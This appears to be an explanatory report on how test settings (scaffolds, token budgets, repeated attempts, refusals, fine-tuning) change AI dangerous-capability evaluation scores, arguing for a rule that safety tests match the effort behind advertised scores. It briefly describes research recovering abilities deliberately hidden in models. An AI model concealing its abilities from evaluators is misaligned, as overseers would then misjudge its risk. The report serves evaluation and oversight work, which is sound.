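# Matching the effort behind AI capability claims in dangerous-capability testing

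## How one model can get two different scores

AI developers test each new model for two purposes. Some tests produce the benchmark scores in the launch announcement, which help to sell the model. Others are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Both kinds of score depend on how the testers set the model up, such as which tools it gets and how many attempts it is allowed. If the dangerous-capability evaluations use weaker settings than the launch tests, they can understate the danger from a model that the same company is advertising as highly capable. A parity rule is meant to prevent this.

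A few weeks before a release, a developer's launch team might want to show what a paying customer could get out of the model, so it plugs the model into the company's best agent software, lets it reason at length and publishes the highest score. The safety team has dozens of tests to run on a fixed budget. It might run each one at default settings, in the same simple set-up it used for the previous model, so that it can compare the scores. Neither team is cheating. The *Best Practice* guide for automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to decide how far to standardize settings based on what they want to learn. A comparison may call for fixed settings, while finding out what a model can do means getting its best performance. The guide also tells testers to weigh thoroughness against cost.

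OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got two very different scores on ARC Prize's puzzle benchmark, depending on the scaffold. A scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness, is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. ARC Prize reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It reached 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. OpenAI printed the 99.9% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, beside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, as TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

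Safety tests run into the same problem. In 2025 OpenAI offered GPT-5's reasoning model in a stronger "pro" setting, which uses extra computation to make parallel attempts at an answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company did not rerun its safety evaluations in that setting because it judged the results from the ordinary setting to be strong proxies. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI still generally relied on results from the ordinary setting but ran separate tests where the extra computation could materially change the risk, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes GPT-5.5 system card detailing safety testing*.

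### The settings a tester can change

Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing budget or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it part science, part craft. Under-elicitation means testing a model so weakly that the result understates its ability.

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. A good prompt may ask for a plan, or for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A bad one can make a capable model fail for trivial reasons. For example, the elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describe cases where a bug cuts off the end of the instructions or the model wrongly assumes that it cannot use the internet. METR calls such failures "spurious" because a small fix removes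 them and they do not reflect the model's underlying ability. It wants testers to fix them, or count the run as a success, before trusting a low score. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* quotes an acknowledgment by Anthropic that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting.

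A model's score also depends on the tools it has, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. Without an interpreter, a model has to do long calculations without running code, but anyone misusing it would give it one.

The scaffold determines how the model uses those tools and what it remembers between steps. Poor memory handling hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the ARC puzzles. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. A scaffold can also coordinate many copies of a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hacking assessment in which OpenAI gave Astra web access, a very high reasoning setting and up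 to 64 subagents, and let it attack a real browser for more than a day.

Many current models have an adjustable reasoning effort setting. Claude Opus 5 has five levels and defaults to "high", with two more above it, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A safety team that keeps the default therefore tests the model below its highest effort. OpenAI's launch scores are "the maximum at any effort", according to a note under its results tables. The highest level does not always give the best score. On the ARC puzzles, Astra did slightly better at "high" than at "max" with its own provider's scaffold, and better with reasoning switched off than at "low" with the standard scaffold. To match a launch score reported this way, a safety team has to try several levels and keep the best result.

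Even at a high effort level, a test usually caps test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The cap may be a token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), a time limit or a limit on the number of turns. Under a tight cap, a model fails tasks it would have completed if allowed to continue. On one set of recent browser vulnerabilities, a 300-turn limit held GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.5%. The model scored 11.5% in an OpenAI run at similar settings where it hit fewer limits. OpenAI kept the 5.5% in its launch table and put the 11.5% in a footnote. On a different hacking benchmark, it removed a six-hour limit for both Astra and Sol to better measure their full abilities.

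### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent try. It fails one try with probability 0.95 and all ten tries with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is therefore 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a success chance *p* and *k* tries, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. The choice of k can affect the score more than other differences do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' published test settings, lists pass@30 for Anthropic's hacking exercises and pass@12 for OpenAI's. A task with a 5% success rate per try has a 79% chance of counting as solved under pass@30 and a 46% chance under pass@12.

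The formula works for a single task, but it gives the wrong answer when applied to an average across tasks of unequal difficulty. On SRE-Bench, a test of taking apart compiled software without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. The actual score was lower because Sol could solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and extra attempts add little in either case. To predict pass@k, a tester has to estimate the chance of success on each task, apply the formula to each, and then average the results.

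Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognize the right answer among the k. Otherwise, most of the gain may disappear. If the user picks one of the ten answers at random, the chance of success falls from 40% back to 5%. When nobody can recognize the right answer, a common way to choose is by vote, where the model answers many times and the most frequent answer wins. OpenAI scored multiple-choice biology questions this way in 2025, with 32 answers to each, a method called consensus@32. Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the model gets a question right in 5% of tries, the vote will nearly always go to a wrong option, while pass@32 would be about 81%.

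The right measure for a danger test depends on how easily an attacker can detect failures and try again. A hacker can see at once whether an exploit worked and can easily discard the failures. Someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may not find the fault until an experiment has failed, and each attempt uses up time and materials. Anthropic once also justified counting one success in ten tries as a pass (pass@10) on the grounds that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique, quotes this reasoning with approval. On this view, pass@10 is partly a forecast of how an improved model would perform.

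### Refusals and further training

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test looks the same as inability. One of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge that written protocols leave out. Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90.00%. The true figure is presumably between the two, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

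A more direct remedy is a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without safety refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI both used such versions in the 2025 tests that the Future of Life Institute compared, but outside testers mostly cannot use them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent organizations trying to test Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. A helpful-only model does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score.

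Testers can go further with task-specific fine-tuning, which means training the model on tasks like those in the test while keeping the test tasks themselves out of the training data. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* names this and prompting a helpful-only model as the two common approaches to elicitation. Some evidence suggests that prompting alone can miss abilities. *The Elicitation Game* describes attempts to recover abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability in the most resistant model. Those were artificial cases, and a released model may hide nothing of the kind. Fine-tuning still matters for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or could be stolen, because anyone who has them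 can do the same training. The Future of Life Institute found no report of task-specific fine-tuning from any of the seven developers it compared.

### What a danger test decides

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" would pose a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat, and the company must have safeguards in place even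 during development.

The developer reports the outcome in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, at High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. Because of the cybersecurity finding, OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of the model, isolated its development systems more strictly and monitored the model's work inside the company.

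If a launch score is too low, the developer loses some sales, so it has good reason to find and fix the mistake. Customers will also find it once they use the model. If a danger score is too low, the developer may release a model without the safeguards its own policy calls for, and it has no commercial reason to look for the error. Someone misusing the model may be the first outsider to discover what it can do.

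The two kinds of result also differ in what they can prove. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds: a model that completes a task certainly has the ability, at least in that setting. That is enough for a launch team, which wants to show that the model can do something. A safety team often wants to show that the model cannot, and a failed test supports that only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says the tests are unlikely to change release decisions much in practice. But where a framework ties safeguards to a capability threshold, a score that is too low gives the company a reason to leave them out.

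The parity rule requires a developer to run its dangerous-capability evaluations with at least as much elicitation as it used for any performance claim it publishes about the same model.

Matching the effort behind capability claims is a minimum standard, and for some dangerous-capability tests it is too low. Mathematics benchmarks don't require removing a model's refusals, so a biology test that only matched the effort behind a mathematics score could leave them in. Attackers may also put in more work than any launch team did. OpenAI calls its results for Astra a lower bound, even after trying a variety of scaffolds and prompts, because longer runs, further fine-tuning or a different scaffold could reveal more capability.

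## How much test settings change the result

Some test settings barely change a model's score, while others can nearly double it. The most detailed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has measured how scores change with the token budget, first in hacking tests and then in other subjects. There is less evidence on scaffolds, and it is less consistent.

### Token budgets in hacking tests

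In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published results from running some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the record of earlier steps as it grew, so that a model could keep track of its work. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the first success came only after the budget passed 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Older models also gained from the extra budget, but the newest, from November 2025, gained more.

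Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling adds the same amount, a test with 10 million tokens would show 17.5%, halfway between the two results, because going from 2 million to 10 million and from 10 million to 50 million are both fivefold increases. If the developer's policy required new safeguards at 25%, the 10-million-token test would not trigger them, even though the model reaches 30% with 50 million tokens.

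AISI's single runs of this length cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because getting reliable success rates means repeating many tasks several times, which someone attacking a single target doesn't need to do. AISI's samples were too small to give precise rates, and it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger AISI study, followed in June. It covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, two of them about hacking. One of the hacking benchmarks has 71 exercises in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models that took it were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so even these scores are lower bounds.

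The other hacking benchmark, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that with up to 100 million tokens, a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The simulated network is small and undefended, and the model starts with access to it, so the result does not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

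Lowering a token cap makes models fail long tasks first, such as attacks with dozens of steps. AISI looked at 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A model needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts in other subjects

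For the five benchmarks outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used the same simple scaffold for all of them and ran every task ten times per model. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer it submitted was right. The model could submit any number of answers, within reason.

To see what ordinary tests miss, the researchers also needed to know what budgets other testers use, but 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they had to estimate the usual budget from limits on time or turns.

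The table shows two gains, in percentage points averaged across the models. The first comes from raising the token budget from the usual size to the larger one. The second comes from splitting the larger budget across ten short attempts, scored by pass@10, instead of using it on one long attempt.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Further gain from ten short attempts |
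|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

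The HealthBench results show most clearly why a rule shouldn't cover only token budgets. Using more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference, but allowing ten fresh attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, by contrast, a longer run produced a large gain and extra attempts a small one. The FrontierMath figures are shaky because they rest on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

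In AISI's public summary of the study, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows much smaller software gains because they are measured from the top of the usual range, and 1 million tokens is near the bottom. A developer that tests with 1 million tokens could therefore miss a lot of capability, while one that already allows 7 million would miss little. The summary also reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, with budgets up to 5 million tokens. This is probably a relative increase, because the average gain in the paper is only 11.9 points, even starting from 64,000 tokens.

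On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each one was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. None of the study's seven benchmarks covers biological weapons, so it does not show how much extra computation would change results on biological-weapons tests.

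### Whether newer models gain more

AISI's summary says that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones do. The paper supports this strongly for hacking and only partly elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose with every tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks. They then compared the models' order by steepness with their order by newness, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 for the hacking exercises, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. With only six models per benchmark outside hacking, the middling values could easily be due to chance.

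By contrast, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into ten attempts on all five benchmarks in the table. On FrontierMath, the three newest models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. If a safety team reports pass@10 but gives each attempt a tenth of the tokens that a launch team gives its single attempt, the safety team may be running the weaker test, even though its test may look more thorough.

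### Scaffolds and tools

In the best-known example of a scaffold effect, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33% of them with a deliberately simple scaffold, which provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%. Top scaffolds typically used more computation, prompts written for the benchmark, and separate steps for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying.

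Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation, compared with 55% and 66% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench probably because people had put far less work into getting good results on it. If so, the smaller gap reflects the imbalance that a parity rule is meant to correct, since developers had focused on the benchmark that helps them sell coding tools.

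That comparison changed many things at once. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried to isolate the scaffold's effect by giving five models the same questions under three scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used the 139 questions in its two easier levels, with three attempts at each. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using a tool. The second has the model write a full plan and then carry it out. The third splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.

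The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, which mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers shrinks the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, the best and worst scaffolds were 4 points apart on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Opus had a larger gap on the harder questions than the two smaller Claude models, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

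The study's design limits these results in two ways. ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Opus improved about equally with those two scaffolds, so the different tools may explain part of its 28-point gain. Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to save money. A model that reasons at length before acting might do some of the planning itself and need less help from a scaffold. Launch scores usually come from models with reasoning on, and the study did not measure the gaps in that setting.

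On the harder questions, ReAct did the most work but did not get the best results. It produced the most text and averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for the planner, actor and rater and 6 for the plan-first scaffold. All five models still scored higher with the planner, actor and rater than with ReAct, although the difference could be chance for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Gemini with the plan-first scaffold cost the least per correct answer and was also the most accurate combination on these questions. A safety team could therefore spend as much as a launch team on every question and still run a weaker test because its scaffold is worse.

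### Why scaffolds mattered less in one large study

A much larger experiment found that two common scaffolds had little effect on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the models refused the right requests. ReAct and a scaffold with a built-in critic each lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

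The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce breaks a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the copies usually did not see the options. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of questions, four of the five models retested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Individual models also differed widely from the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

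Scaffolds may still matter a lot in dangerous-capability evaluations, despite this result. Gringras measured how models tend to behave, whereas a hacking test measures what they can do. A model can answer a multiple-choice question in one step, which leaves a scaffold little to add, but breaking into a network takes many steps, and the model has to remember what it has already tried. The ReAct scaffold in this experiment also offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the question's own text, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs.

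The experiment does suggest that another setting, the format of the question, can change a capability score. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, models got 85.4% right when given a list of options and 76.2% when they had to write their own answer. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the written ones. A few questions also made little sense without their options. Gringras did not try multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology like OpenAI's, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

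### When a tight cap makes sense

AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks how fast AI hacking ability is growing. Keeping this cap fixed lets AISI compare new models with old ones. It summarizes each model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Under the cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

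The cap also keeps the test hard enough to be useful. AISI says the newest models succeed so often without the cap that it can't calculate a time horizon for them. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI says its results understate what the models can do because of the cap and the simple scaffold.

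A 2.5-million-token test is a reasonable way to compare this year's models with last year's, but a poor way to find out whether a model could carry out a long attack. In AISI's later work, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the set, as AISI had described it earlier in the year, takes only 12 hours. But even if the true figure were 7 hours, a developer that took the 2-hour estimate as its model's limit would greatly underestimate the model.

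The token cap can also distort the trend. Because newer models make better use of extra tokens in hacking tasks, AISI found that progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the higher cap and 67 to 91 days with the lower one. Using the same setting for every model makes a comparison fair only if the setting limits them all to a similar degree.

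A capped score is harmless if readers know about the cap, but academic practice suggests that they often won't. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of published papers that test language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, though the papers tested particular models in particular set-ups. The audit did not cover developers' safety reports, but readers can misinterpret a low score there in the same way.

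Testers can get both a comparable score and a high one from a single set of long runs if they record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Those records also give the score at every smaller token budget. AISI could use the result at 2.5 million tokens for its trend and the result at 50 million for its estimate of risk. METR (2026) likewise treats a score as varying with the money, time or tokens spent.

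The same records help to show whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens:

rate of improvement = (score at cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They treat a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as nearly flat. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 42% within 50 million. The rate is 2 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the model was still improving when the test stopped and 42% understates its ability. A rate near zero is more reassuring, but only for the set-up tested. A better scaffold, different tools or fresh attempts could still raise the score, as the ten attempts did on HealthBench after extra tokens had stopped helping.

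## How to write the rule

Anyone drafting a parity rule has to decide which public statements set the standard, which dangerous-capability tests have to meet it, what has to match, and what justifies an exception. The third decision is the hardest because "at least as much elicitation" could mean the same settings, the same amount of work, or an equally good result. A developer can meet the rule on one reading and fail it on another.

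### Which claims set the standard

The standard comes from a headline claim, a performance result that a developer publishes to promote a model. Developers publish benchmark scores in launch posts, system cards and later blog posts. If the rule covered only launch posts, a developer could avoid it by publishing its best score a week later. It is safer to count any numerical result on a named test, wherever the developer publishes it. If a better score appears after release, the developer should rerun the danger tests.

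The rule has to leave out slogans such as "our most capable model yet", because they give a safety team nothing to match. It can cover a score published without settings, because the developer knows the settings even if readers don't. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim made without its elicitation settings is a claim about one test configuration. The rule should therefore require the developer to record how it got each score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has a usable list: the model's name and version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, how the testers accessed it, its configuration, its tools and memory, and its computing budget. The developer should also record the number of attempts and the scoring method. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, already proposes that evaluators disclose at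 least the system they tested and its settings, along with the purpose, method and caveats.

Launch tables usually include other companies' models. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with public weights, found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the other models under one set-up. A rival's copied score doesn't reflect how hard the developer worked on its own model, so it shouldn't count. An outside tester's score for the developer's own model should count if the developer repeats it in its advertising. The developer should then get the settings from the tester.

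The rule also has to tie the claim to a version of the model. If a company advertises a score from a specially trained coding variant, testing the general version for hacking ability isn't enough. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, goes further. He wants developers to train versions specifically for the danger tests, to see how far a model can be pushed on an ability such as designing a new bioweapon. Adler writes that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it was following through. According to the discussion under the essay, companies sometimes have specialized versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. A parity rule could at least cover specialized versions that already exist, since testing them requires no extra training.

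### Which tests have to meet it

The rule should cover the tests a developer relies on when it concludes that a model is below a capability threshold. Danger tests with other purposes, such as AISI's capped test for tracking trends, needn't comply. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, offers a way to identify the tests the rule should cover. Under STREAM, a developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability being tested. For full marks, it must also give the score ranges and state whether it chose them before running the test. In STREAM's worked example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A higher score is weak evidence that the model has it and calls for more testing.

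Parity matters most when the score is below a threshold. If a model already passes the threshold by scoring 75% with poor tools, better tools won't make it look safe, though they might show that it has also reached a higher one.

The rule should also exclude tests of safeguards, which have to run with refusals and filters switched on to check whether they hold up. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either alone can mislead. The parity rule applies only to the results without safeguards.

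Some tests can't use a modern scaffold. Running 64 subagents, for example, would add little on a multiple-choice quiz. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A developer that advertises its model as an agent needs at least some danger tests in which the model can act as one. In a human uplift trial, where people attempt a task with a model's help, parity would mean giving participants the tools and reasoning settings behind the headline claim.

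### Three forms of parity

Suppose a developer advertises a score of 80% on a software benchmark. Its launch team got that score with the company's coding scaffold, which keeps notes on the project and runs the project's own tests after every change. The team set the highest reasoning effort and allowed 10 million tokens and one attempt per task.

The safety team tests the same model's hacking ability with a simpler scaffold that has a command line and a Python interpreter. It uses the same reasoning effort and allows ten attempts with 20 million tokens each. When the team runs this set-up on the software benchmark and scores a single attempt, as the launch team did, the model scores 62%.

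| Form | What the developer must do | Result in the example | How a weak test could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings parity | Use the same or a stronger value of every setting | Passes on reasoning effort, tokens and attempts; unclear on the scaffold | Generous limits with a poor scaffold |
| Effort parity | Spend at least as much computing and engineering time | Depends on how the rule counts engineering time | Long hours of badly aimed work |
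| Result parity | Get close to the advertised score with the safety team's set-up | Fails by 18 points | A set-up tuned to the advertised benchmark but poor at hacking |

Settings parity is the easiest form of parity to check, because most of the settings are numbers in a log. The drafter has to specify both the token budget per attempt and the total. The safety team should test the model at the reasoning effort used for the headline claim, as well as at the team's own setting.

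A developer usually makes many headline claims, each with different settings. It makes more sense for the rule to match whole set-ups than to take the highest value of each setting separately. The safety team would start with the headline claim closest in kind to the danger test. For a long hacking exercise, that would probably be a claim about long software tasks. Combining the highest values could require far more effort than the developer used for any headline score. Suppose one score came from a single attempt with 50 million tokens and another from 32 attempts with 64,000 tokens each. The safety team would then have to make 32 attempts with 50 million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens per task.

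Effort parity allows for different scaffolds, but it is harder to measure. Suppose the launch team spent 30 working days on one benchmark, while the safety team spent 40 days on 20 danger tests. The safety team did more work in total but spent only two days per test, so whether it passes depends on whether the rule counts total time or time per test. The rule also has to specify whether to count the years that product engineers spent building the coding scaffold. Even an accurate count of effort is a poor guide to quality. In Starace's experiment, the scaffold that did the most work was not the most accurate.

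Result parity avoids these accounting problems by testing the safety team's set-up on a task where the developer has already shown what the model can do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, had earlier suggested something similar. Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer that keeps its scaffold secret should show that the scaffold works. It could compare the scaffold with the best relevant public one, using the same model, or run it on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, where public scaffolds provide a baseline. The team that runs the specialized tests might also run general benchmarks, since good scores there are evidence of good prompting and scaffolding. Result parity uses the developer's advertised score as the baseline.

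Official guidance includes a similar check, but its purpose is to detect whether outside testers have been given a degraded copy of the model, such as one with a shorter memory. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, tells testers to check that early results are "broadly consistent with developer-reported scores" and to investigate large gaps. The guide doesn't cover tests of agents, but the network plans to give those particular attention in its next round of guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

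### How close is close enough

A rule based on results needs a tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on how many tasks the benchmark has. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance tends to move it) is

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

if the two runs are independent. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. On a benchmark of that size, scores of 80% and 62% give a standard error of 2.3 points. A tolerance of 5 points would be about twice that, and a gap of 18 points is far too large to be chance. With only 50 tasks, the standard error would be 8.9 points, and an 18-point gap would be only just outside the usual range of luck.

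A fixed tolerance in points is too loose near the top of the scale. If the launch team scores 99% and the safety team scores 94%, the safety team is within a 5-point tolerance, but its set-up fails six times as often. For high scores, the drafter could instead limit the ratio between the two teams' failure rates.

If the safety team's set-up scores 18 points lower than the launch team's on software, the safety team has to find out why by reading the records of tasks that only the launch team's set-up solved. The hacking score may not be too low by the same amount. Suppose 11 of the 18 points come from the simple scaffold dropping early messages, so that the model can no longer see what it has tried. That would probably hurt a long hacking attempt too, so the team has to fix it and rerun the hacking tests. Suppose the other 7 points come from not running the project's own tests after each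 change. If the hacking tasks have nothing equivalent, the developer can explain those points without fixing them.

### Why scaffolds cannot always be ranked

In the example, settings parity didn't determine which scaffold to use because "stronger" has no fixed meaning for a scaffold. One scaffold is clearly stronger than another only if it does at least as well on every relevant task. Suppose the coding scaffold used for the launch scores 80% on the software benchmark and 30% on the hacking test, while the simple one scores 62% and 45%. Neither is stronger overall, and forcing the safety team to use the coding scaffold would lower the hacking score from 45% to 30% and make the model look safer.

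METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for problems of this kind, where a fix that works for one set of tasks may cause trouble on another. An agent that checks every step catches more mistakes, but it may use up its token budget before finishing. Summarizing the earlier record saves space but can lose information the model needs later.

In practice, a developer should try both scaffolds on a sample of the danger tasks and use whichever does better. Similarly, under METR's guidelines, a developer with several scaffolds or fine-tuned versions should use the best-performing one. The developer can run several to find it, or run only some and explain why it expects those to do best, for instance because they led on a relevant benchmark. In the example, the safety team would keep its simple scaffold and justify that choice with the hacking comparison.

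Picking the best of several set-ups can exaggerate a score, because the best one may have scored highest partly by luck. NAAIMES suggests tuning on about 70% to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final result. If a dangerous-capability test is small, that split may leave too few tasks, and the developer may do better to accept a slight overestimate.

### What excuses a departure

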